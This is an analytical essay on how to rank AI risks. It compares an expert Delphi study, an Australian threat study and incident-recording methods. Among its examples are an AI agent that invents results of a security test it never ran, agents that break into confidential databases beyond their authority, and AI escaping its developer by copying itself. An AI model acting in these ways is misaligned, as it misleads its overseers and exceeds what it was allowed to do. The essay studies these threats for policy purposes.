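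The harm scale may also favour some risks. It puts $100 billion in damage and a million deaths at the same level, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, far below what most rich governments would use. A mainly financial risk can therefore reach the catastrophic level more easily than one that mainly kills people. Saeri and colleagues accept that the examples at each level might not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

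All the probabilities may be too high. The participants study AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. Overestimating every risk by the same factor would not change their order, but the errors are probably uneven, because experts can check their estimates of cybercrime against past losses and have no such record for misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

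Adding the probabilities would also be wrong, because the categories overlap. If a race between companies led one to release a model that a criminal then used in a cyberattack, the experts could reasonably have counted the result under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

### What mitigation changes

Even assuming pragmatic mitigation, experts gave five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. They put dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12 per cent each, and concentrated power and inequality with unemployment at 11 per cent each. Weapons and cyberattacks is again the only category of the five that always needs an attacker.

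Competition fell furthest among the leading risks, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, but the question itself may explain part of the drop. Competition is dangerous because it stops companies and governments from taking sensible precautions, so experts who assumed that everyone would take them were assuming that much of the problem was already solved. The researchers also deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, so one expert may have imagined a new testing law and another a few voluntary promises.

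The figure for concentrated power fell less, to 11 per cent. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Security measures that restrict access to the best models could increase this risk, and a government that ranked only adversaries would leave that effect off its list.

### Accidents and attacks on one chart

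Governments have long had to compare dangers as different as floods and bombs, as Britain does in its national risk assessment. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is severe but still plausible. They estimate how likely a flood or an industrial accident is over the next five years, mainly from past records, models and expert advice. For an attack, they look only two years ahead and consider the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

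Officials then score the damage from both kinds of danger on the same scale and plot every scenario on one chart of likelihood against impact. Intent affects how likely a bombing is but not how bad it would be, because a hospital without power has the same problem whatever caused it. The likelihoods cover different periods, so comparing them requires an adjustment. A 10 per cent chance over two years is about a 23 per cent chance over five if the annual risk stays the same.

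In 2025 an Australian study applied the British method to AI. Its 64 participants had expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They assessed five threats, which Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity behind the study, describes:

- An unreliable agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for instance by inventing the results of a security test it never ran.
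- An unauthorised agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend.
- In open-weight misuse, someone strips the safeguards from a model whose weights its developer has published.
- Access to dangerous capabilities means that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.
- In loss of control, an AI system escapes its developer, for example by copying itself.

Participants judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They then judged how bad the harm would be if it occurred. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs.

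| Threat | Needs a human attacker? | Rated likely by | Rated high impact by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | No | 71% | 48% |
| Open-weight misuse | Yes | 52% | 67% |
| Unauthorised agents | No | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | Yes | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | No | 18% | 74% |

A ranking limited to human adversaries would omit both the threat that most participants thought likely and the one they thought most damaging, loss of control. In the study, 54 per cent expected loss of control to be catastrophic if it happened, compared with 42 per cent for access to dangerous capabilities. Catastrophic meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. Treating AI systems as possible adversaries would add loss of control and unauthorised agents to the ranking, but not unreliable agents, which are trying to do what their users asked.

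Good Ancestors' example of an unauthorised agent was one that breaks into confidential databases to complete market research. Hugging Face suffered a very similar intrusion by agents less than a year later. Participants in the Australian study did not have to guess why an AI system might target a particular company, because they started from a way the system could exceed its authority. This supports the safety engineers' claim that working back from the harm gives a more complete list.

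The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that participants still ranked a form of misuse, access to dangerous capabilities, as their top priority overall. The study put its chance at 40 to 50 per cent and its damage at A$2 billion to A$20 billion, and put the chance of loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. If misuse caused A$10 billion in damage, its expected loss at a 45 per cent chance would be A$4.5 billion. Loss of control, at a 15 per cent chance, would have the same expected loss if it caused A$30 billion in damage. The study's top damage level starts at A$20 billion and has no upper limit, so the scores can't show which threat has the higher expected cost.

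The 71 per cent of participants behind the high score for unreliable agents may have been predicting something expensive but quite ordinary, since a single bad software failure at a bank could cost A$20 million. The researchers chose all five threats in the study because they considered them matters of national security, and they included none from competition or dependence, so the study can't show what share of all AI harm has an attacker behind it.

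In The Strategist, the same researchers go further and compare loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence, using Britain's assessment as the benchmark. Pandemics have happened many times and nobody has seen a lasting loss of control, yet putting the two on one chart makes them look equally well understood. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI law, so it has an interest in such comparisons.

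The Delphi study offers only partly independent support, because its many contributing authors include Greg Sadler, who led the Australian study, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the American survey. All the estimates in the Delphi and Australian studies date from before the break-ins of 2026.

### Data that would settle more

Investigators could begin by recording several causes for each incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, where investigators look for causes at four levels: the organisation, supervision, the conditions beforehand and the unsafe act itself. At OpenAI, the agents' intrusion was the unsafe act, and the shared package service was a condition that made it possible. The decision to continue after the June alarm was a failure of supervision, and pressure to release models quickly might be an organisational cause. Recording these causes in separate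 fields, rather than giving each incident a single label for intent, would let analysts count how many incidents a human attacker started and how many would have been harmless if someone had fixed an ordinary fault.

Incident databases would need to use the same fields. In slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST in May 2026, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, proposed common data fields and a form of monitoring modelled on public health. Epidemiologists have a technique for estimating how many cases they have missed, by comparing two lists that different people compiled:

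estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose journalists and insurers each keep a list of AI incidents. The journalists list 200 attacks and the insurers 150, with 60 on both lists, so the estimated total is 500. They also list 200 and 150 accidents, but only 15 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 2,000. Either list alone would suggest that attacks and accidents are equally common, but the estimates make accidents four times as common. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents tend to be on both, so the true totals would probably be higher.

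Analysts would also need to know how often people use AI. If accidents double while hospitals treat ten times as many patients with AI systems, each use has become safer, even though total harm has grown. A random sample of hospitals, banks and power companies could supply figures for both harm and use. Researchers would check a year of each organisation's records for unreported failures and attacks, and estimate the cost of each. A few hundred organisations might be enough to compare everyday accidents with everyday attacks, but would almost certainly be too few to include a rare disaster that could do more harm than all the other cases combined.
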